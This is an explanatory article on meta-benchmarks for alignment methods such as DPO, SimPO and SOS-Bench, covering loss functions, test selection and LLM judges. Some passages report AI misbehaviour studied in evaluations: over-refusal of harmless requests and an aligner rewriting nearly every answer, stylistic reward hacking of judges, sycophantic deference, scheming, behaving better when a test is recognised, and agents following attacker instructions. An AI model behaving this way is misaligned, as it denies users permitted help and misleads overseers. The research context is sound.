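# Meta-benchmarks for comparing alignment methods: how they are built, reproduced and read

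## Post-training methods and the problem of comparing them

A meta-benchmark is a fixed set of existing tests for language models, with fixed rules for running the tests, scoring the answers and combining the scores. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use meta-benchmarks to compare the training methods that turn a raw language model into a safe and useful assistant. Dozens of these methods have appeared since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most came with a paper in which the new method beat several older ones, but these results can't be combined into a ranking because each team trained different models on different data and tested them in different ways.

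### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers feed it a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. If the prompt is "My smoke alarm keeps chirping. How do I make it stop?", the model may well continue with a second complaint about smoke alarms, because one complaint often follows another on a web forum.

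Post-training covers every change to a model's weights after pretraining. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. If the prompt asks why a smoke alarm is chirping, the example answer might read: "A regular chirp usually means a low battery. Put in a new one and press the test button. If the chirping goes on, the alarm may be too old and need replacing." Training raises the probability the model gives to each token of that answer.

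SFT gives a model no signal that a bad answer is bad. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred answers only and tracked the probability of the rejected answers to the same prompts. The model learned what a conversation looks like but not which replies people want. The probabilities of preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones.

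Preference optimisation adds the missing contrast between better and worse answers. A person, or another language model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The alternative to the answer above might be "Take the battery out and the noise will stop", which answers the question but leaves the household without an alarm. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up one preference pair, and a typical dataset holds tens of thousands of these pairs.

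The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. They fit it using the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The probability is 0.5 when the difference is 0 and about 0.88 when it is 2. Developers then train the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards odd text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or towards repeating a handful of high-scoring answers across prompts.

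### What each method needs

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for that last step. It needs a reward model, a reference model and fresh samples, which are answers that the language model writes during training and the reward model scores. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also lists a value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. PPO uses the preference pairs only through the reward model.

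Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also trains on fresh samples but drops the value function. It draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*). It still needs a source of reward, such as a reward model or, for a mathematics problem, a check of the final answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a fixed dataset of preference pairs and a reference model. Because it requires no reward model and no new samples, it takes much less compute than PPO and is much simpler to run.

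KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, trains on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable instead of on pairs. Companies can gather these labels more cheaply than comparisons. The method still uses a reference model.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) needs preference pairs but no reference model. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss plus a penalty on the rejected answer, so a developer can turn a pretrained model into an assistant in a single stage.

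SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also needs only preference pairs. Unlike ORPO, it has no SFT term in its loss, and its designers apply it to a model that has already gone through SFT.

### The DPO and SimPO losses

A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and the difference between DPO and SimPO lies entirely in theirs. Rafailov and colleagues began with the RLHF objective and solved for the model that maximises it. The solution lets one write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and the reward model drops out. The DPO loss for a single preference pair is then:

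$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("w" for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for losing). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset.

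The quantity $\Delta(y)$ measures how much training has changed the log-probability of an answer $y$. At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for every answer and every pair has the same loss. The loss falls as the log-probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the largest effect on the weight updates.

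In DPO, $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from the reference model. It comes from the RLHF objective, where it weights the penalty for that drift. For the formula to give the preferred answer a probability of 0.88, the term inside $\sigma$ must equal 2. The two values of $\Delta$ must then differ by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by 200 when $\beta = 0.01$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from the reference model.

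Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and put an average in place of each $\Delta$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

The new symbols are $|y|$, the number of tokens in an answer, $a(y)$, the answer's average log-probability per token, and $\gamma$, a positive target margin by which the preferred answer should lead. The other symbols keep their meaning, except for $\beta$. Because the formula has no reference model, $\beta$ no longer sets the penalty for drifting from one and simply scales the difference in $a(y)$ between the two answers. The term inside $\sigma$ reaches zero when that difference is $\gamma/\beta$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together determine the size of the target lead.

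The values of $\beta$ used in DPO and SimPO thus differ in scale. Meng and colleagues searched values of 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. SimPO spreads $\beta$ over the length of the answer, so a $\beta$ of 2.0 gives each token in a 200-token answer a weight of 0.01, at the low end of the DPO range. Anyone who copies a $\beta$ value from one method to the other will train a very different model.

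Dividing by length corrects a bias against longer answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, all of them negative, so a longer answer nearly always has a lower total. In the smoke alarm pair, the preferred answer has roughly 40 tokens and the rejected one roughly 10. If every token has a log-probability of −1, the totals are −40 and −10, and the preferred answer scores 30 lower only because it is longer. A loss based on totals would push the model to inflate the probability of long text to close this gap. Dividing by length gives both answers −1, so neither is penalized for its length. The average is also close to the measure that guides the model when it generates text.

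Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by answer length to test its effect. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons won, corrected here for length. Without the division, their Mistral model's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its output became long and repetitive. DPO doesn't divide by length, but its reference model partly compensates, because a long answer has a low total log-probability under both models. The correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

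### Why the original papers cannot settle the matter

The designers of DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO all published experiments in support of their methods. The set-ups have little in common.

| Method | Starting models | Preference data | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B | Film-review sentiment, Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues | Reward against drift; win rates with GPT-4 as judge |
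| KTO (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | Pythia 1.4B to 12B, Llama 7B to 30B, later Mistral-7B and Llama-3 | For the Pythia and Llama models, a mixture of Anthropic's dialogues, OpenAssistant and SHP | Win rates against the SFT example answers, with GPT-4 as judge |
| ORPO (Hong and colleagues) | OPT 125M to 1.3B, Phi-2, Llama-2 7B, Mistral-7B | Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench |
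| SimPO (Meng and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback prompts, in some runs with new answers | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |

DPO scored 61% on Reddit summaries and ORPO scored 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2, but these win rates are not comparable because DPO was judged against human-written summaries and ORPO against GPT-4's answers.

Results on the same test may still not be comparable, because the starting model can affect the score more than the method does. Meng and colleagues applied DPO and SimPO to two versions of Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model that they had put through SFT themselves and the finished assistant that Meta had released. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 18.2% from the first starting point and 40.3% from the second, and SimPO scored about 4 points higher each time. Meta's assistant scored 26.0% before any further training, which is more than SimPO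 achieved from the other starting point (22.0%). If one team had reported SimPO from the weaker start and another had reported DPO from the stronger, DPO would have seemed far better.

The ranking of ORPO and DPO reversed when one group trained both methods. Hong and colleagues reported 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2 for their best Mistral model trained with ORPO, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr, a Mistral model that another group had trained with DPO. However, Hong's model was also trained on a cleaned version of the preference data. With the uncleaned version, ORPO led by 0.34 points, well within the uncertainty of about one point on each score. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral with both methods, following Zephyr's procedure, ORPO again scored 12.2% on the same uncorrected win rate, while DPO rose to 12.5%.

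Tuning effort probably explains part of such shifts. Every method has settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate (the size of each training step), and a designer has more reason to tune them for a new method than for an old one. Meng and colleagues suspect that earlier papers used poorly tuned baselines, and they tuned all the methods in their comparison. Even so, the ranges they list allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO, mostly because SimPO has the extra constant $\gamma$. Uneven tuning can also put the new method at a disadvantage. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned $\beta$ and warned that their results might understate what DPO can do.

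The choice of test can also change which method looks best. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, DPO beat both KTO and ORPO on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score in all four training set-ups, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the same Mistral models scored 42.2% with ORPO and 38.5% with KTO, but about 22% with SimPO and DPO, which was below the 28.1% of the SFT model they started from.

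### Two forms of meta-benchmark

With a meta-benchmark, developers don't choose the tests used to evaluate their own methods. Developers already publish averages over many tests when they release a model, but Feuer and colleagues point out that the selection changes from one release to the next, which makes cherry-picking easier. If the list of tests and the rule for combining them stay fixed, nobody can leave out a test on which a model did badly.

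The simpler form of benchmark scores finished checkpoints (saved sets of model weights). It accepts any model, regardless of who trained it or how, so it compares whole recipes, which include the starting model, data, method, settings and order of stages. A higher score shows that one recipe produced a better model on these tests, but not whether the method, the data or the starting model caused the difference.

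The other form also prescribes the training. Its users retrain every model from the same starting point on the same data and change only the method, so a difference in score is much easier to trace to the method. This takes far more computing time per entry, and the result applies to the chosen conditions, which may not be the ones a developer cares about. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, makes this distinction, noting that suites such as Stanford's HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard evaluate models but do not control how they were trained.

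SOS-Bench is a meta-benchmark that scores checkpoints by combining 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Feuer and colleagues released it in September 2024 and published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

OXRL, which Xiaoyi Li released in March 2026, also prescribes the training and puts 51 methods into one codebase. Users can add a method by writing its loss function. Li used OXRL for about 240 training runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO.

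## Choosing the tests and saying what they measure

The 19 benchmarks in SOS-Bench supply 152,380 test items in all. Feuer and colleagues wrote no questions of their own, so the meaning of a high score depends on which benchmarks they chose and on the label they gave to each of the three groups. (SOSBench, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, is a different benchmark that tests how models handle scientific hazards.)

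### The contents of SOS-Bench

| Group | Items | Component tests |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA, MATH (hardest level), MuSR, five parts of LiveBench |
| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval, one part of LiveBench |
| Safety | 129,090 | BBQ, SALAD-Bench, JailbreakHub, ToxiGen, DTToxicity, WMDP, CDNA, WildGuardTest, BeaverTails, XSTest, StrongREJECT, SGXSTest |

The first group tests skill as well as knowledge. MMLU-Pro, its largest test with 12,000 items, consists of exam questions from many subjects. An invented example would ask which gas makes up most of Venus's atmosphere and offer up to ten options, and the model would earn a point for choosing carbon dioxide. The group also includes competition mathematics (MATH), reasoning over long stories (MuSR) and LiveBench's coding and data-analysis questions, all of which depend more on skill than on facts.

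IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check. A typical item might be: "Explain how a smoke alarm works in at least 200 words, without using a comma." A script counts the words and looks for commas, so the model can get full marks even if its explanation is wrong.

The safety group is the most mixed. StrongREJECT contains requests that a model should refuse, such as help with a fraud. XSTest adds harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill the weeds on a garden path, and a model loses marks for refusing these. BBQ tests for social bias with short stories. One story might describe a pensioner and a student in a phone shop and ask which needed help with a phone. If the story gives no clue, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the pensioner has relied on a stereotype. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could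 help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Feuer and colleagues score it by inverse accuracy, so a model scores higher when it gets more questions wrong.

Feuer and colleagues describe SOS-Bench as almost seven times larger than Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard 2, which they believe was the largest earlier suite that users could run themselves. That leaderboard already used IFEval, MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA, MATH and MuSR, so nearly all of the growth comes from safety items. These make up 85% of SOS-Bench, including 38% from BBQ alone, while instruction following makes up less than 0.5%. Whether this imbalance distorts a combined score depends on the weights, but it does affect precision, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points for instruction following and 0.3 points for safety.

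### The definition of "better aligned"

The three groups stand for three principles that Askell and colleagues set out in 2021 and that the AI company Anthropic made popular: an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Feuer and colleagues chose them because they are widely known and largely uncontroversial. They then tied each principle to one group of tests. Model A is more honest than model B if and only if it does better on world knowledge, more helpful if and only if it does better on instruction following, and more harmless if and only if it does better on safety. Writing $K$, $I$ and $S$ for the three scores, the full definition is:

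$$K_A > K_B, \quad I_A > I_B \quad \text{and} \quad S_A > S_B \quad \Longrightarrow \quad A \text{ is better aligned than } B$$

Each lead must be statistically significant. The definition is silent about pairs in which each model leads on something.

The weakest of the three links is the one between honesty and knowledge. Feuer and colleagues argue that a model cannot tell the truth if it does not know what the truth is. That makes knowledge necessary for reliably telling the truth, but "if and only if" also requires it to be sufficient, which it is not. Suppose a model picks carbon dioxide in the exam but then agrees with a user who insists that the answer is nitrogen. The model knew the fact and said something else, but its knowledge score is unaffected. The definition would also rank a model that knows less, and readily admits it, as less honest. Further evidence against the link comes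 from the honesty benchmark MASK, cited by Petrova and Burden (2026) in *Pressure Reveals Character*, whose designers found no correlation between honesty and general capability.

The argument for helpfulness has a similar gap. Other things being equal, a model that understands its instructions is at least as helpful as one that does not, but it may not be more helpful. IFEval also mostly checks form, such as whether a response follows an instruction to avoid commas. A user who asked about smoke alarms would probably prefer a correct explanation that broke this instruction to an incorrect one that followed it.

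A model that refuses everything would get full marks on any harmlessness test that contains only forbidden requests. SOS-Bench partly guards against this by including XSTest and SGXSTest, which both contain some harmless requests, but the two tests make up only 550 of its 129,090 safety items. The requirement to lead on all three groups is a stronger safeguard, because a model that never answers would score nothing on knowledge. It does not catch milder over-refusal, however. A model that refuses too many medical or legal questions may lose few points, because exam questions and formatting tasks seldom look dangerous enough to trigger a refusal.

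WMDP creates a conflict within the definition. Its questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 75% under inverse accuracy, while a model that knows the answers scores close to zero. A training method that improves a model's biology and chemistry will tend to raise its knowledge score and lower its WMDP score. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it means the same improvement makes the model both "more honest" and "less harmless".

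Finally, the definition leaves most pairs of models unranked. Feuer and colleagues published scores for six versions of one model, one with SFT alone and five with a different preference method added. On the raw scores, one model leads in all three groups in only 4 of the 15 possible pairs. If the three scores were unrelated, this would happen in a quarter of pairs (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). The count of 4 is also uncertain, because the paper gives two safety scores for the DPO model, 46.8 and 48.5, and using the higher one reduces the count to 1. No pair clearly meets the requirement of statistical significance, since the largest gap in instruction following is 4.3 points and each of those scores has a margin of error of about 3.5.

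An incomplete ranking prevents a developer from hiding a loss in safety behind a gain in knowledge, which a single average would allow. But a developer who has to choose one of the six models gets almost no help from the definition and must decide how to weigh safety against knowledge.

Feuer and colleagues concede much of this. They write that honesty involves more than world knowledge, and that objective measurements of the three principles "remain aspirational for the time being". They accept that no measure can cover everything that matters, and mention that earlier researchers have emphasised qualities such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness and fairness. They also call it controversial to assume that one model can be better aligned than another in a single, unified sense, and they leave languages other than English to future work.

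### Safety scores and general capability

Feuer and colleagues use knowledge tests to measure honesty, so they openly count a capability as part of alignment. Researchers can do the same unintentionally when they use tests labelled as safety tests. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, examines this problem. The basic check is to rank a set of models by general ability and again by safety score, then see how closely the two rankings agree. If they agree closely, a developer can raise the safety score by making a model larger and announce progress on safety when only the model's general ability has improved.

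Petrova and Burden report that Ren and colleagues found strong correlations with capability for many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games, was an exception. Its scores correlated negatively with capability, so it must have been measuring something else.

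A test can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. More capable models may really be less likely to repeat falsehoods, and users benefit from that whatever the cause. But if a better pretrained model would have raised a safety score anyway, the rise is weak evidence of what the alignment method contributed. This matters most for suites that score finished checkpoints. Retraining every model from the same starting point removes much of the problem, but not all, because post-training itself can change capability, as it did for school mathematics in Meng and colleagues' Mistral models.

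SOS-Bench allows a partial check because Feuer and colleagues report scores for the three groups separately. If a model's safety score rises while its knowledge score stays the same or falls, better general knowledge is unlikely to explain the gain.

### Whether tests with the same label agree

Safetywashing is one example of a problem with construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists usually check that two tests of the same concept give similar results (convergent validity) and that tests of different concepts give different ones (discriminant validity). In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed problems of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reports that Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in 2026 and found recurring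 gaps between the behaviour that a benchmark measures and the risks that its designers make claims about.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the psychologists' checks to 56 benchmarks. It measures agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests with the same label agreed consistently, but safety tests with the same label often did not. For tests labelled as measuring refusal, safety detection or bias, the correlations varied widely and were frequently close to zero or negative.

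Individual answers showed the same pattern, though the contrast was smaller. One can predict a model's answer to an item from its standing on a trait shared by all tests with the same label (capability or safety), or from its standing on that particular test. If tests with the same label measure one thing, the second prediction should be hardly any better than the first. The second prediction's AUC, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, was higher by 0.012 for capability tests and 0.032 for safety tests. The difference between the two kinds of test is clear, but on this measure even the safety tests have a good deal in common.

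Weak agreement between safety tests could mean that many of them are badly made, or that safety is not one property. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) supports the second explanation. It argues that safety benchmarks are normative because they assess a potential for harm as well as performance, and that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model. An ability that helps a chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm. If safety is not one property, there is no reason to expect a test of bias to agree with a test of refusal. But this does not explain why two tests of refusal disagree, and bad test design seems a more plausible explanation there.

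An average over many safety tests is hard to interpret. The safety group in SOS-Bench combines refusals, social bias, hate speech and hazardous knowledge, and BBQ supplies 45% of its items. Another team could choose twelve different tests, also call them "safety" and quite possibly rank the models differently. The problem is much smaller for the world-knowledge group, because capability tests with the same label tend to rank models similarly.

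### Other choices of dimensions

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in March 2026) divides alignment into five axes: factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. It compares LLaMA-7B models trained with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, and no method led on all five axes. The axes describe the text a model writes, whereas much of SOS-Bench measures whether the model can pick the right option.

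Factuality here means that an answer is accurate and complete. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, compares each of the tested model's answers with a reference answer, and the score is the share that are at least as good as the reference. For diversity, the tested model answers each prompt 16 times, and three similarity measures show how much the answers vary. The conciseness score penalises text that the user did not need. SOS-Bench largely ignores conciseness, since a long-winded answer that ends with the right result still counts as correct.

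The safety axis combines how often a model goes along with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and a judge's broader assessment of harmlessness, which covers matters such as privacy and stereotypes. A model that refused everything would do well on the first measure but badly on the second, so Janiak and colleagues have built a check on excessive refusal into the score.

Proactivity measures how a model refuses. Suppose someone asks how to disable the smoke alarms in a neighbour's flat because they keep going off. A bare refusal is safe, but one that suggests contacting the landlord is more useful, and only the second counts as proactive. Longer answers tend to score higher on proactivity and lower on conciseness, so a method that leads on both is doing more than making answers longer.

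Janiak and colleagues also measure every axis on two kinds of prompt, those that resemble the training data and those from other sources. They call the first score minus the second the generalisation gap. A method might score high on safety with familiar prompts but much lower with unfamiliar ones, and an average over both would hide the drop. They acknowledge that the separation is imperfect, because safety datasets cover so many subjects that it is hard to find one clearly unlike the training data.

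Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, had a wider range of techniques to compare. Besides ordinary assistants they tested models that see a few worked examples in the prompt, and "aligners", which are separate models that rewrite another model's answers. Their framework, known as *MEAL*, has four dimensions:

- Alignment detection: can the model tell whether a given answer is harmful?
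- Alignment quality: do judges prefer the corrected answer to the original?
- Efficiency: how much time and memory does the technique need?
- Robustness: how far does the model comply with 313 forbidden requests, with and without tricks to get round its safeguards?

Although efficiency is not a form of alignment, it makes sense to include it when some of the techniques require running a second model after the first.

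Detection and robustness are worth measuring separately because recognising harm and avoiding it are evidently different abilities, at least in two models tested on both. On one set of answers, Meta's Llama-3-8B assistant was far worse than IBM's Granite assistant at spotting harmful content, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.44 compared with 0.85. Yet when the two models received forbidden requests, they were almost equally safe, with scores of 0.020 and 0.025 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. SOS-Bench puts tests of both abilities into one group, which includes ToxiGen, built for detecting hate speech, and StrongREJECT, built for testing refusals.

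The aligners show why measuring quality alone is not enough. Judges preferred the corrections of IBM's granite-aligner to the original answers in about 99% of cases, the highest rate for any technique, but it gave the least protection against jailbreaks of the three aligners. For example, when the model was forbidden to use the usual refusal phrases, a Granite model scored 0.575 for harmfulness without an aligner, 0.496 with granite-aligner and 0.111 with ethical-aligner.

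Ethical-aligner rewrote nearly every answer, harmful or not, a weakness similar to that of the model that refuses everything. Azmat and colleagues counted a substantial rewrite as detecting harm. By that standard, the aligner caught 99% of the harmful answers in one test, but only about 18% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Judges often preferred the original text. A benchmark made up only of attacks would have ranked the aligner near the top.

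Azmat and colleagues did not find a sensible way to combine the four dimensions into one number. A judge's preference and a harmfulness score measure different things, and putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. Azmat and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the user, much as SOS-Bench's definition does for most pairs of models.

### Conduct over several turns

Most of these tests consist of one prompt and one answer. Petrova and Burden argue that they often show what a model knows about good behaviour rather than how it behaves. A model may correctly answer that lying is wrong and still lie to avoid admitting a mistake. To find out whether it does, a tester needs to create a situation where behaving well has a disadvantage, which usually takes more than one message.

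Their suite has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories. SOS-Bench has rough counterparts to honesty, safety and robustness, but not to non-manipulation (the largest category, with 239 scenarios), corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight from people) or scheming (which includes power-seeking and sabotage over long tasks). Some scenarios come from Bloom, a program that generates tests from a description of a behaviour, and some from Petri, a tool that probes models for worrying conduct. The team wrote others by hand, and people reviewed all the machine-made ones.

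In one scenario, a user presents a business plan with flawed finances. The model points out the flaw, and the user replies that they have been through a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it defers to the user's claimed authority without new evidence. Deferring is the same kind of failure as in the Venus example, and a multiple-choice finance test would miss it. Many scenarios include a follow-up message only if a referee model finds signs of weakness in the first answer, which avoids unnecessary further testing when that answer was already firm.

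Realistic conversations have no answer key, so Petrova and Burden use a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade behaviour from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its grades had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human raters, but it rarely agreed with them on which faults a model had shown (an F1 score of 0.11). The judge may therefore give sound overall grades but misidentify the faults behind them, which is a problem for anyone using the suite to find out what a training method has changed.

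Across 24 models, those that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and Petrova and Burden conclude that there is a general alignment factor, similar to general intelligence in people. This seems to conflict with the weak agreement among safety benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Part of the difference may arise because all 904 scenarios share one judge and one style of construction, whereas the 56 benchmarks came from many teams. The sample is also small for identifying a common factor, with fewer models than behaviours. General capability could contribute to the factor too, since several of the strongest models of the time scored highest. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large 3 finished last, below the much smaller Mistral Small 3.2.

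Long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out many steps, are even harder to cover. Petrova and Burden give models simulated access to tools, and Agent-SafetyBench provides 349 environments for agents to act in. Adding one such test to a meta-benchmark would not be enough, because different tests can rank models differently. Lipton and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and compared 12 models on four of them, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports low agreement between the four. An agent can also look safe because it lacks capability. It may start to follow an attacker's instructions but lack the skill to finish, and a benchmark that counts only completed attacks would then score it as safer than a more capable version of the same agent. WASP, a test of attacks on agents, deals with this by recording partial progress separately from completed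 attacks.

Another gap is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Petrova and Burden include behaviour under evaluation in their scheming category, and they asked people to rate 100 of their scenarios for realism. The average was 4.10 out of 5. The rating for how likely the situation was to arise in real use was lower, at 3.86, partly because some scenarios are deliberate attacks. The scenarios therefore seem fairly natural to people, but they may not seem natural to a model, which may notice clues that people overlook, such as a simulated tool that responds too neatly. SOS-Bench is not disguised at all, and an exam question with ten options is obviously a test.

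## Scoring the answers with known solutions or with a model as judge

SOS-Bench checks every answer against a known solution or a fixed rule. That works for exam questions, but most of what people ask an assistant has no single correct answer. Researchers must score open-ended replies by paying people to read them or by using an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. Judges are faster and cheaper than people, and many papers on new training methods now depend on them. Feuer and colleagues list 19 such papers and count eight that used only LLM judges in the main text, including seven of the ten from 2024.

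### From 500 questions to one score

Feuer and colleagues studied the judge benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto in detail. Its 500 questions come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Many of the questions are technical, such as a request for a chatbot that can answer questions from CSV and PDF files.

The model under test answers all 500 questions, and the judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In the standard settings of the time, the baseline was GPT-4-0314 and the judge was a later version of GPT-4. The judge is instructed to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in the other two, and consider how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It then gives one of five verdicts: a tie, or a slight or significant win for either answer. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the judge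 compares each pair again with the order swapped, which produces 1,000 verdicts per model.

The benchmark turns these verdicts into a score with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that RLHF uses for preferences between answers. Each model $i$ has a strength $\xi_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

The fit finds the strengths that make the actual verdicts most probable. A slight preference counts as one win, a significant preference as three, and a tie as half a win for each side. The final score is the probability of beating the baseline, as a percentage.

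Suppose a model has 150 significant wins, 250 slight wins, 200 ties, 300 slight losses and 100 significant losses. With each tie counted as half a win and half a loss, it gets 800 weighted wins (450 + 250 + 100) and 700 weighted losses. Since each model is compared only with the baseline, its fitted strength is log(800/700), or 0.13, above the baseline's. This gives a win rate of 53.3%, which is 800 divided by 1,500. If every preference counted once, the win rate would be exactly 50%, so the model's lead comes entirely from counting significant preferences three times.

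The benchmark uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. It draws 1,000 verdicts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and fits the model again. It repeats this 100 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the confidence interval. For models that score near 50%, the margin can be as large as 4 points.

The judge, the baseline and the instructions stay the same in every draw, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from choosing them. Feuer and colleagues varied these choices with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Changing the baseline affected the ranking most, and changing the judge's instructions also had a considerable effect. The baseline matters partly because preferences need not be transitive, so model A may beat the baseline more often than model B does and still lose to B in a direct comparison. Swapping the order of the answers and having the judge write its own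 answer both take extra computation but made very little difference.

Replacing the questions with ones from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians did not change the ranking much either. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that judges' scores depend little on the subject. It could also mean that the better models were better at both kinds of question.

### What the judges rewarded

For their first experiment, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions so that it had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They set no weights for the five criteria and told the judge not to mix criteria or favour longer answers. The models under test included many versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training, several GPT models and OPT-125M, a very small and weak model.

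The team then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. These are the averages over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges apply their own weights and give the most weight to style and completeness. They think this explains why one of the 8-billion-parameter models ranked above GPT-4. The smaller model had learned to give long, didactic and blandly polite answers to everything, a behavior they call "stylistic reward hacking".

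For the second experiment, the researchers took the model with the highest score and put the same kind of fault into all of its answers. GPT-4o-mini, instructed not to change any facts, rewrote the answers to make them repetitive, very short or sarcastic. The researchers added the factual errors themselves, changing one important fact in each answer. To save money, they also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

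| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Shortened | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model's score of 40 would fall to about 35 if each of its answers contained an error, and to less than 2 if each were sarcastic. Sarcasm is annoying, but a false statement can harm a user who relies on it, so few people would choose these penalties for a measure of alignment.

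### Other explanations for the results

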